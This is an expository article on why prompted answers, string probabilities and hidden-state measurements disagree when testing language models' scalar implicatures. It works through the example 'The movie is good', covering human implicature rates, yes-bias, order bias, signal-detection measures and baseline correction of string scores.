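# Why prompted answers and internal measurements disagree about pragmatic reasoning in language models

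## Pragmatic inference and what can be measured inside a language model

Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means from what a sentence literally says. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Researchers disagree about whether language models can do it too, partly because they measure the ability in different ways. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers can ask a model in ordinary words what a speaker meant, or they can skip the question and examine the numbers the model computes as it processes the speaker's sentence. The two methods often give different results, even for the same model and the same sentence, which makes it unclear whether the model lacks the ability or the test fails to bring it out.

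The discussion below uses one example throughout, in which Mary says, "The movie is good." Her sentence does not strictly imply that the movie is not excellent, since an excellent movie is also good. But a listener may well think that if Mary had found the movie excellent, she would have said so.

### What is said and what is meant

The standard account of such cases goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he imagined someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The reply is that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but might mean that the friend is the type to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice called this unstated meaning an implicature.

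According to Grice, listeners can recover implicatures because they assume that speakers are cooperating. He expressed this assumption as a set of maxims: speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Mary's case depends mainly on the first two. "Good" and "excellent" form a scale, because everything excellent is also good but not the reverse. "The movie is excellent" would therefore have been more informative, and a cooperative speaker who believed it would have said it. Mary did not, so the listener concludes that she believes it to be false. Adding this to the literal reading of her sentence, "at least good", gives the pragmatic reading, "good, but not excellent".

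A scalar implicature is an inference from a speaker's use of a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. For example, listeners often take "some" to mean "not all". This inference assumes that the speaker knows whether the stronger claim is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Fred asks Gina whether she knows if all athletes smoke, and she replies that some do. She most naturally conveys that she doesn't know about the rest.

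Other implicatures depend almost entirely on the conversation around them. In an example from the same entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party. She answers, "I have to work," and he understands that she is not going. This inference involves no scale of weaker and stronger words. If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, the same answer would have told him only that she was going to work. Scalar implicature has become a popular test case partly because a test of "some" or "good" can present a sentence on its own, while a test of indirect answers like Barb's also needs the question.

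Speakers can also take back, or cancel, a conversational implicature. *What could have been said?* (Ronai and Xiang, 2024) contrasts two examples. "The movie is good. In fact, it's excellent" is an ordinary thing to say, but "The movie is only good. In fact, it's excellent" is not, because "only" makes the exclusion of stronger words part of the sentence's meaning. Cancellation separates what a speaker implies from what the words commit the speaker to. An implicature can also be cancelled without words, when everyone present can tell that the speaker is understating or does not know the full facts.

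### How often people draw the inference

Van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2016), in *Scalar diversity*, tested 43 word pairs and found that people draw implicatures from some far more often than from others. Experimenters had long studied "some" and "or" and assumed that other words would behave the same way. In the 2016 study, twenty-five people read short statements and answered a yes-or-no question about each, such as "Would you conclude from this that, according to John, she is not brilliant?" A "Yes" counted as drawing the implicature. Benz, Bombi and Gotzner reprint the rates for every pair in *Scalar diversity and negative strengthening* (2018). The rate was 100% for "cheap" and "free", 96% for "some" and "all", and 37% for "good" and "excellent". Hardly anyone (4%) concluded from "tired" that a person was not exhausted. This variation is called scalar diversity, and Ronai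 and Xiang reproduced it with 60 pairs and 40 participants, getting rates from 2.5% to 95% with a mean of 38.71%.

Examples are worth checking against these tables before use. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) and *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) both give "warm" and "hot" as a pair that rarely yields the inference. But van Tiel and colleagues found a rate of 75% for this pair, and the second paper's own grading puts it in the second strongest of five groups. "Tired" and "exhausted" is a much safer example of a weak pair.

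Researchers only partly understand why the pairs differ so much. Van Tiel and colleagues found that the inference is more common when the stronger word marks the end of a scale, as "free" does for prices, and when the two words lie further apart in strength. But according to Ronai and Xiang, these two properties accounted for only 10% and 3% of the variance. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, had more success using language models to estimate how strongly a listener would expect the stronger word as an alternative in a given context. They found that this expectation helps to predict human rates, both across pairs and from one use of the same pair to another. Across pairs, it did so reliably only when they counted alternatives by meaning rather than by exact wording.

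Even for a single pair, then, the human rate can change a great deal depending on the question that comes before. When Ronai and Xiang had another speaker first ask a question containing the stronger word, such as "Is the movie excellent?", the average rate over their 60 pairs was 61.23%. After a question containing the weaker word, such as "Is the movie good?", it was 34.53%. The question with the stronger word makes clear which alternative is relevant, and Mary's reply answers that question only if it is read pragmatically.

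How experimenters ask the question also matters. In *Scalar inference calculation through the lens of degree estimates* (2025), Ronai and Xiang point out that the usual question gives participants the word "excellent", which they might never have thought of themselves. They cite an earlier comparison by Geurts and Pouscoulous in which 62% of responses showed the "not all" inference when participants answered a question of this kind, compared with 34% when they judged whether a sentence with "some" correctly described a picture in which "all" was true.

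A "No" is also hard to interpret, because people often hear "not excellent" as a polite way of saying "not good". When Benz and colleagues asked 40 people directly, 56% drew that conclusion. A participant who hears the phrase this way will answer "No" when asked whether Mary thinks the movie is "not excellent", even if they understood her to mean "good, but not excellent". The experimenter will then wrongly record a literal reading. Across the 43 pairs, those whose stronger word invited this extra reading tended to have lower implicature rates. The effect explains only some of the variation in these rates, since earlier experiments that avoided negation in the question found comparable variation.

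### Why there is no simple answer key

Scalar implicature is therefore hard to test with a benchmark, where each item normally has one right answer. Neither reading of Mary's sentence is a mistake. The literal reading is logically permissible and apparently more common, since 63% of van Tiel's participants answered "No" (subject to the caveat above about "not excellent"). The reasonable standard is the rate at which people draw the inference for this pair, in this context, with this form of question.

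If a researcher scores "Yes" as correct for every pair, a model that always answers "Yes" gets full marks, even though it differs from people by 96 percentage points on "tired" and "exhausted". Cho argues in the steering paper that pushing a model towards pragmatic readings on every item produces implicatures where people draw few or none, so a human-like model has to reproduce the differences between items. A human rate of 37% summarises yes-or-no answers from a group of people, so treating it as equivalent to a probability of 0.37 that one model assigns to the word "Yes" is an assumption, though often a convenient one.

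### From Mary's sentence to a model's answer

To process "The movie is good", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for a token at a given layer is called its hidden state, so a sentence has one hidden state for each token at each layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at "good" can carry information about "The movie is" but not about anything that comes later.

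At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's hidden state into scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the score of token w, then

P(w | context) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The probabilities therefore add up to one. To produce text, the software selects a token from this distribution, often the most probable one, appends it to the context and runs the whole computation again. If the context happens to be a question, the tokens that come out are the model's answer.

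Researchers take measurements at three points along this path. The most familiar measurement, taken at the end, is a **prompted judgement**, the answer a model gives when asked in words about a sentence or its meaning. Cho's comparison of evaluation methods uses Mary's sentence to collect such judgements. Cho asks the model whether one can conclude "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good", and tells it to respond with Yes or No. The wording is adapted from the experiments with people, who had to decide what Mary thinks. Cho's prompt leaves out the speaker, which could matter because it makes the question closer to one about logical consequence, to which the right answer is "No".

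**String probability** is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text in a given context. Researchers can measure it without asking the model a question. They supply the text and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. If "not" and "excellent" are single tokens, the probability of "not excellent" after "The movie is" equals the probability of "not" after those words times the probability of "excellent" after "The movie is not". For Mary's item, Cho places "The movie is good" first and compares the probability of "The movie is not excellent" with that of "The movie is excellent". The more probable sentence counts as the model's preferred interpretation.

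The third place to measure is earlier in the computation, at the **hidden states**. In the steering paper, Cho extracts them at several layers for three sentences. For Mary's item, these would be her original statement, the version with "excellent" and the version with "not excellent". Cho counts the interpretation as pragmatic if the vector for the original is closer in direction to the vector for "not excellent" than to the vector for "excellent". Another common approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states.

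In Mary's example, both of Cho's comparisons use "The movie is excellent" to represent the literal reading, but that is a stronger claim than Mary made. Someone who takes her literally accepts that the movie may be excellent without concluding that it is. A low score for "not excellent" in these comparisons is therefore poor evidence of a literal reading, whichever measurement produces it.

Papers in this field often call both string probabilities and hidden states "internal", though the word is slightly misleading for string probabilities. They come from the model's output distribution, which the software also uses to generate the answer to a prompt. Researchers sometimes even score prompted judgements by probability, comparing the values for "Yes" and "No" instead of letting the model write a reply. The difference is that a string probability is measured on a sentence itself, such as one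 about a movie, with no question about that sentence. Researchers can obtain string probabilities without opening up the model if the company that runs it reports token probabilities, but companies don't always do so. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, mention that OpenAI withdrew access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Hidden states are inside the model, and outside researchers can normally study them only if the developer has released the model's weights.

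### Competence and performance

To interpret disagreements between the measurements, Hu and Levy use a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s between competence, a person's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, a tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence and picks the wrong verb form still knows the rule. Hu and Levy suggest that if this distinction applies to language models, string probabilities are the natural place to look for competence, and answers to prompts are performance. A model might fail a prompted test because it cannot report on information that its probabilities reflect. Their evidence covers word prediction, plausibility and grammar, but not pragmatic inference.

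The linguist Roni Katzir, whose argument Hu and Levy discuss, rejects the distinction between competence and performance for models. A person who gets a sentence wrong may get it right with more time, but a model computes its full next-word distribution every time, from the same fixed weights. Katzir therefore considers a model's errors to be errors of competence, which extra time would not fix. Hu and Levy reply that models do sometimes correct their errors when the prompt contains worked examples or when they can write out reasoning before answering. This reply seems fair, and it shows that a single failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. It does not establish that string probability measures that knowledge.

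There is reason to doubt that string probability is a good measure of pragmatic inference. It reflects grammar fairly directly, because people write "the keys are" far more often than "the keys is". An implicature, however, is content that a speaker conveys without putting it into words. If Mary says that the movie is good and her listener understands her to mean "not excellent", she has little reason to add "The movie is not excellent". A model that predicts text well might therefore give that sentence a low probability. Cho, who applied Hu and Levy's framework to scalar implicature, concludes that neither prompting nor string probability captures a stable competence. Hidden states do not resolve this either, because a vector can contain information that has no influence on what the model writes.

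## How a prompted judgement is produced and scored

To answer a question about what a speaker meant, a model has to draw the inference and also give its answer in the required format. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of models on "some" and "or". One of its prompts contains a speaker's sentence, "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and a second statement, "Not all teenagers criticize Guy", followed by the question "Would you conclude that the speaker believes the second statement is true?" "Yes" and "No" are labelled A and B in an order that changes from trial to trial, and the model has to reply with only the letter.

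To give the pragmatic answer, a model has to interpret the question as being about the speaker's belief, infer "not all" from "some", match that inference to "Yes", find the letter that stands for "Yes" on this trial, and make that letter the most probable next token. Only the inference from "some" to "not all" is pragmatic. The other steps are task demands, which are things a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from developmental psychology. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes task demands from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into word problems adds task demands.

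### Where the steps go wrong

Any of the other steps can fail even when the model makes the inference. Kou and colleagues also asked models whether, if the first sentence is true, the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. A model could understand the speaker to mean "not all" and still correctly choose "may be true or false", because "some" does not strictly rule out "all". GPT-5 and two Claude models gave the pragmatic answer on at most 9% of items in this format, but this is weak evidence about how they understand speakers.

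A better prompt can also raise scores. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a short summary of Grice's theory before multiple-choice questions about irony, indirect requests and other implied meanings, and told the models to use it in their reasoning. Accuracy rose in every model, by between 3.2 percentage points (Llama-3.1-8B) and 9.6 (phi-4). The weights did not change, so plainer prompts had understated what these models could do. It is less clear whether the summary helped by clarifying the question or by supplying a method for drawing the inference.

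Some models fail only at the last step, which is giving a valid answer. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 8.1% of Kou and colleagues' prompts in prose without an option letter. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to give a valid answer on 26.2% of calls at its largest reasoning budget, and the researchers consider its results uninterpretable. Counting such replies as non-pragmatic treats a formatting problem as a pragmatic failure, while dropping them may leave an unrepresentative set of items.

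A model can also produce the right label without making the inference. When Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B answered without reasoning first, it gave the same literal answer on every item in all three formats that Kou and colleagues tested it in. It would have scored perfectly on items where the literal reading is correct. Another model might answer "Yes" regardless of what the speaker knows, just because "some" and "not all" often occur together in text.

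### Formats for the question

The yes/no format presents one candidate interpretation, while a forced choice presents two, such as "Mary thinks the movie is good but not excellent" and "Mary thinks the movie is good and possibly excellent". The forced choice therefore doesn't depend on how strong an inference must be to count as a "Yes". On a rating scale, the model might rate from 1 to 5 how likely it is that Mary thinks the movie is not excellent. For a free reply, the researcher asks only what Mary meant, so the question doesn't contain the word "excellent".

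The response format can change a model's answers. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found that models judged value statements and the sentiment of texts more negatively in a binary format than on a continuous scale. If the same holds for implicatures, models will look more literal in a yes/no test like Cho's, where "No" is the literal answer, than on a rating scale.

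Free replies avoid this problem, but someone has to classify them. Kou and colleagues had language models sort replies into pragmatic, literal and hedged. The best of these raters reached a kappa of only 0.57 against labels agreed by a panel of human experts (kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), so the researchers based their main results on fixed answer options. Agreement was much higher in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), where two model judges classified replies to moral dilemmas and agreed on 99.3% of them, a kappa of 0.985. This is probably because Huang's models had to state which of two courses of action they would take, whereas a reply can explain Mary's remark sensibly ("She liked it") without settling whether she thinks the movie is excellent.

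### Ways to score the answer

Researchers can let the model generate text and find the answer in it. Or they can skip generation and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the labels, such as "A" and "B", as the next token. This always yields a result, even when the model would have written a paragraph instead of a label. They can also leave out the labels and compute the probability of each option's full wording after the question. This is still a prompted judgement, because the scored text answers a question.

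When researchers score an option by its full wording, each additional token tends to lower the option's probability, so they often average over tokens to compensate. Some phrases are also more common than others regardless of the question. To correct for this, researchers can compare an option's probability after the full prompt with its probability after a prompt that lacks the story and the question.

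Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, applied these methods to a single set of pragmatic items. The items came from an earlier experiment with people and covered irony, indirect speech, metaphor, deceit, humour, coherence and Grice's maxims, but not scalar implicature as such. Each phenomenon had 20 to 40 items, with two, four or five options per item. The researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and text-davinci-002), LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and FLAN-T5-XL with 3 billion. They tried two further methods. In one, the model rated each option on a five-point scale, and the option's score was the average rating, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each rating. The other compared vectors for the prompt and the option, without using the model's answer.

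Label probabilities gave the best results for three of the four models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, generated text did slightly better, and even the full wording beat the labels. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied by phenomenon. Ratings and vector comparison generally did worse. The choice of method seemed to matter most for the weaker models.

Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that researchers who are free to choose among scoring methods can unintentionally overstate their results, and they suggest deciding on the analysis in advance. Their own ranking of methods is a poor guide to which one to use today, because it rests on one small English dataset and on models that are now several generations old. Agreement between two methods also doesn't prove that either is unbiased. On general multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026)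 reports that models' tendency to choose popular wrong options persisted whether answers were scored by their labels or by their full wording.

### Task demands and model size

Hu and Frank asked whether task demands hold back weaker models more than stronger ones, much as they hold back younger children more than older ones. They compared a more demanding and a less demanding test of the same ability in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For digit puzzles and trick reasoning problems, the model either had to produce the answer or only had to give it a higher probability than the alternatives. For word prediction and grammar, they compared prompting the model with measuring the probability it gave to strings.

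The less demanding test generally gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models grew. This interaction between size and method was statistically significant for digit puzzles (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick problems. The grammar result is the weakest of the three. In two of the five model families, the gap hardly changed with size, and prompted answers stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On digit puzzles and word prediction, the less demanding test gave better results early on.

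None of these tasks involves pragmatic inference. All 13 models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and the researchers used only one wording for each prompted task. The study is still a good reason not to infer from a small model's wrong answer that it lacks the ability being tested.

Newer models handle prompts much better. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) reports that prompting's accuracy advantage over likelihood-based methods grows with model size. It attributes this to instruction tuning mainly improving the step from a preference to an answer, while leaving the underlying probabilities largely unchanged. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that forced choice outperformed string probability in some larger models on sentences that differ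 only in which word carries the stress. When a large current model gives a literal answer, trouble with the format is therefore a less likely explanation than it was in 2024, though a preference for particular answers is still quite possible.

### Yes-bias

A model may lean towards one answer word whatever the question. Researchers usually call this yes-bias, although the lean is often towards "No". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether the word expressed agreement or disagreement. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found a moderate one in 12 open-weight models on questions about arithmetic, reading comprehension and everyday knowledge. In Cho's yes/no test, a lean towards "Yes" will look like pragmatic skill, and a lean towards "No" will look like literal reading.

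One remedy is to ask about both interpretations and compare the answers. This is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of P(Yes)/P(No), which is zero when the two answers are equally probable and positive when "Yes" is more probable. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model whether Mary thinks the movie is good but not excellent, and the log-odds of "Yes" are +2.0, a probability of 0.88. When the researcher asks separately whether she thinks the movie is good and possibly excellent, the log-odds are +1.5, a probability of 0.82. "Yes" is the more probable answer both times, although the two interpretations are incompatible. If the lean towards "Yes" adds the same amount to both figures, subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves +0.5, in favour of the pragmatic reading.

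Even this difference might come from the wording of the two candidates rather than from Mary's remark. To find out, the researcher can delete the remark and ask again. If the log-odds are still +2.0 and +1.5, the remark did not affect them.

Kou and colleagues ran a similar check on real models. Reasoning before answering raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of pragmatic answers by 19.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of "Yes" by 7.9 points when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. They then asked whether the speaker had left the second statement open, a question whose pragmatic answer is "No". Here, reasoning lowered the rate of pragmatic answers by 13.0 points. Much of the apparent gain was therefore a stronger tendency to say "Yes".

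Bhatt and Ivanova correct a model's lean toward one label without asking a second question. They average the log probability of each label over a sample of questions, half with the correct answer "Yes" and half with "No", then subtract each label's average from its score on the remaining questions. A sample of 100 is generally enough. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same label about 91% of the time, and the correction raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%. An older method, which estimates the lean from prompts with "N/A" or similar in place of the question, raised accuracy only to 70.8%.

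This kind of correction is awkward for scalar implicature because it needs questions with a single right answer, and items like Mary's don't have one. A researcher could instead estimate the lean from control questions with clear answers, such as whether Mary thinks the movie is terrible. But corrections rarely transfer well. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, a correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 22% of transfers between datasets and 10% of transfers between prompt formats.

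### Order bias

In a forced choice, an option's position can affect the model's answer more than its content does. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the pragmatic option are +1.2 when it comes first and −0.8 when it comes second. The average, +0.2, is a slight preference for the pragmatic reading. Half the difference, 1.0, is the bias towards the first position, which is five times as large as that preference.

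Pasternak combines log probabilities over both orders in this way, while Hu and Frank mark each order right or wrong and average the marks. Their method would give the invented item 50%, the same score a model with no preference would get.

Averaging removes the bias completely only if it is the same size in both orders. It also leaves other biases in place, as Huang found when testing ten frontier models on moral dilemmas. In a yes/no question, a model might favour the word "yes", the option printed first, or the affirmative verdict, which means agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang measured these biases separately on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, combining a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on the same yes/no test, at −0.08.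 But when neutral labels replaced the answer words, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict.

Biases of this kind had the most effect when a model was nearly undecided. A bias of 1.0 toward the other answer reverses a preference of 0.2, but not one of 3.0. This matters for items like Mary's, on which people are divided.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal-detection theory puts these corrections in a general form. It describes an observer who answers "Yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the evidence separates cases that deserve a "Yes" from cases that do not. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

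d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, or how often the model answers "Yes" when "Yes" is right, and F is the false-alarm rate, or how often it answers "Yes" when "No" is right. z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and a positive c means a bias towards "No". In the invented yes/no example, the difference of +0.5 between the two log-odds corresponds to sensitivity, and their high average of +1.75 reflects a criterion that favours "Yes".

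To use these measures on implicatures, a researcher needs some items where the inference is warranted and others where it is not. Kou and colleagues provide both by writing scenarios in which the speaker has checked either every object or only some of them.

Suppose one model draws the inference in 90% of scenarios with a fully informed speaker and 80% of those with a partly informed one, while another draws it in 20% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 0.44, with criteria of −1.06 and +1.06. On a test with only fully informed speakers, they would score 90% and 20%, although they are equally poor at telling the two situations apart. The gap between the two kinds of scenario varies widely among real models. Kou and colleagues found a gap of 84.0 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort, but only 4.2 points for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on.

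An extreme criterion can hide good sensitivity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and had them rate their confidence. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked an AI-written message as more likely to be AI than a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where chance is 50%. GPT-5.4-mini's did so only 20% to 34% of the time. A shifted threshold cannot push this figure below chance, so the evidence behind that model's answers must have favoured the wrong label. Judging authorship is very different from interpreting implicature, but a model that gives only literal answers could also have an extreme criterion rather than poor sensitivity. Its label probabilities may show whether it still separates the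 items where people draw the inference from those where they do not.

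## String probability as a measure of pragmatic inference

Multiplying token probabilities quickly gives a tiny number, so researchers usually take logarithms and add. For a string s with tokens w₁ to w_N in a context c,

log P(s | c) = Σ log P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where the sum runs over n from 1 to N. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.7 and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. Some papers report surprisal, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

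The probability of a single string means little by itself, so researchers compare minimal pairs. The two texts in a pair differ only in the feature under test, and the preferred one is expected to have the higher probability. For example, a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should assign a higher probability to "The keys are here" than to "The keys is here".

### Why matched pairs work for grammar

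Some linguists object to this rule. People can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, so if probability reflected grammar, there ought to be a threshold with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple theory of how text comes about. A writer has a message m to express and usually words it correctly, but makes an error with some small probability ε. For a grammatical string, and for an ungrammatical one that is a single error away from it, this gives approximately

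log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant.

When a grammatical and an ungrammatical string express the same message, subtracting one string's log probability from the other's cancels the effect of the message and leaves only the effect of the error. If the strings express different messages, the difference between the messages can easily outweigh the error. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

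Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using four base models. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when their meanings were less similar. Where human ratings existed, log probability tended to drop more within a pair when acceptability dropped more. Within the English pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled the English sentences across pairs, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. That figure came from the best of five scoring formulas, and raw total log probability did worse.

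### What changes when the message goes unsaid

Mary's example has the opposite structure. "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" are both grammatical, so they differ in their message. Comparing their probabilities is still not an ideal test of interpretation, because P(m) is the probability that a writer goes on to express a message, and listeners infer many things that writers leave unstated.

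It is hard to predict whether this raises or lowers the scores. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) modelled speakers who follow Grice's maxims strictly. Such a speaker would hardly ever add "I have a cat" after saying "I have two cats", because the listener already knows it. A low probability for the second sentence would then be a sign that it follows from the first.

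In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, by comparing how probable a sentence was after another sentence with how probable it was after itself. On the general datasets, the result was the opposite of the original prediction, as sentences that followed logically from the previous one tended to be more probable than those that didn't. On targeted items, "and" and "or" fitted the prediction, but "all" and "some" did not. The likely reason is that real writers repeat themselves, sum up and spell out conclusions. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. The researchers estimate that strictly Gricean speakers would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000.

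These results concern logical consequence, and an implicature is less redundant to state because the listener can't be certain of it. Still, the results show that a researcher can't simply reverse the rule and count a low probability for "The movie is not excellent" as evidence that the model has drawn the inference.

There are also many ways to say that a movie falls short of excellent. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability. If a question calls for something to bathe in, "bathtub" takes probability away from "whirlpool bath", though either answer would be correct. In the same way, "It's nothing special" and "I've seen better" take probability away from the one sentence the researcher scores.

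### Negation, length and frequency

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The movie is good" a model gives "The movie is not excellent" a score of −14.0 and "The movie is excellent" a score of −11.5. The literal reading then scores 2.5 higher than the pragmatic one. But the negated sentence has an extra word, "not", which would lower its score whatever sentence came before.

Averaging over tokens is unreliable because the result can depend on whether the totals include a full stop. If the two sentences have five and four tokens, the averages are −2.80 and −2.88, and the pragmatic reading now scores higher. If the same totals include a full stop, there are six and five tokens, the averages are −2.33 and −2.30, and the literal reading scores higher again. Leaving out the full stop is also a problem, because the score for "The movie is excellent" then covers texts that continue "in parts".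 *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of how models treat improbable and impossible events, adds a full stop to every continuation to mark the end of the sentence.

Averaging can also overcorrect, because the second piece of a word is often nearly certain given the first. A word split into tokens scoring −6.0 and −0.2 averages −3.1, which is higher than a one-token word's −4.0 even though the split word is less probable. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports this problem in tests of subject-verb agreement, where after early training the average always favoured two-token singular verbs over one-token plurals. Dividing by the number of characters is no better for short answers. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, objects that it changes the balance between "yes" and "no" because "no" has fewer letters.

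None of this accounts for how common a phrase is. "An airfryer" is less probable than "an oven" in most contexts because people write about ovens more. *Shades of Zero* counts how often each phrase occurs in text and checks whether the effect of interest remains after controlling for those counts. For Mary's example, a more direct method is to measure how the scores change when her remark is removed.

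### Baseline correction

In the invented example, the scores without "The movie is good" are −15.5 for the negated sentence and −11.0 for the other.

| Sentence scored | After "The movie is good" | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie is not excellent" | −14.0 | −15.5 | +1.5 |
| "The movie is excellent" | −11.5 | −11.0 | −0.5 |
| Difference | −2.5 | −4.5 | +2.0 |

Mary's remark has moved the model 2.0 units towards the pragmatic reading. Writing a for her remark (the anchor), n for the negated sentence and e for the other, the corrected score is

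[log P(n | a) − log P(n)] − [log P(e | a) − log P(e)].

Each bracket is the pointwise mutual information between the remark and a sentence, which measures how much more probable the remark makes the sentence. If "not" lowers a sentence's probability equally in both contexts, that effect cancels out, as do the effects of length and general frequency. A shift of 2.0 multiplies the odds in favour of the negated sentence by about 7.4, raising them from roughly 1:90 to 1:12.

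The raw and corrected scores don't contradict each other. "The movie is excellent" is still the more probable continuation, but less so than before Mary spoke. Experimenters ask people what they would conclude from her remark, and the shift seems closer to that than the raw score does. Cho's direct comparison used raw probabilities, and the Qwen2 models scored very low on it.

Holtzman and colleagues tested baseline correction on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, none of them about implicature. It gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the size of the model. It did badly on HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible ending for a passage. The largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% with the correction, 57.6% with raw probabilities and 77.2% with averages over tokens. The wrong endings in HellaSwag are often strange even without the passage, and subtracting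 the baseline removes that information.

The choice of baseline also matters. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists three options: an empty context, a marker for the beginning of a text, and a placeholder such as "Answer:". Holtzman and colleagues found that probabilities without any context varied wildly, because models don't learn to predict excerpts without context, so they used a short lead-in such as "because". "The movie is not excellent" would be an odd way to begin a text, and almost any earlier sentence about the movie might make it more natural. A better baseline for Mary's remark would therefore be another sentence about the movie, such as "The movie is long". If "good" shifted the result only 0.2 units more than "long" did, most of the original shift had little to do with scalar implicature.

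Even with a good baseline, the score can shift for other reasons. "The movie is good. The movie is excellent" is awkward without "in fact", and that awkwardness could lower the second sentence's score whether or not the model interprets "good" as "good but not excellent". A shift of zero is also not a natural boundary between the two readings. The corrected score is more useful for comparing word pairs, such as checking whether the shift is larger for "some" and "all" than for "tired" and "exhausted", as it should be if the model resembles people.

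### Scoring the same words in different contexts

Another way to avoid these confounds is to keep the scored text fixed and vary what comes before it. Holtzman and colleagues did this by putting the cause before the effect. As reasons for a bar closing, "it was 3 AM" scored about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, though they mean nearly the same thing. When the reason came first, "the bar closed" scored about −12 after either one.

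Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Pragmatic Competence in LLMs*, used string probability to measure a pragmatic inference. "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" suggests that she detests them because they are arrogant and rude, although the sentence doesn't say so. Pan and Kehler measured the probability of the continuation ", and I don't know why." A reader who has inferred the reason should find this continuation surprising. For comparison, they replaced "detests" with "babysits", the description with "who live in La Jolla", or both. The study used 60 items, each with four versions like these.

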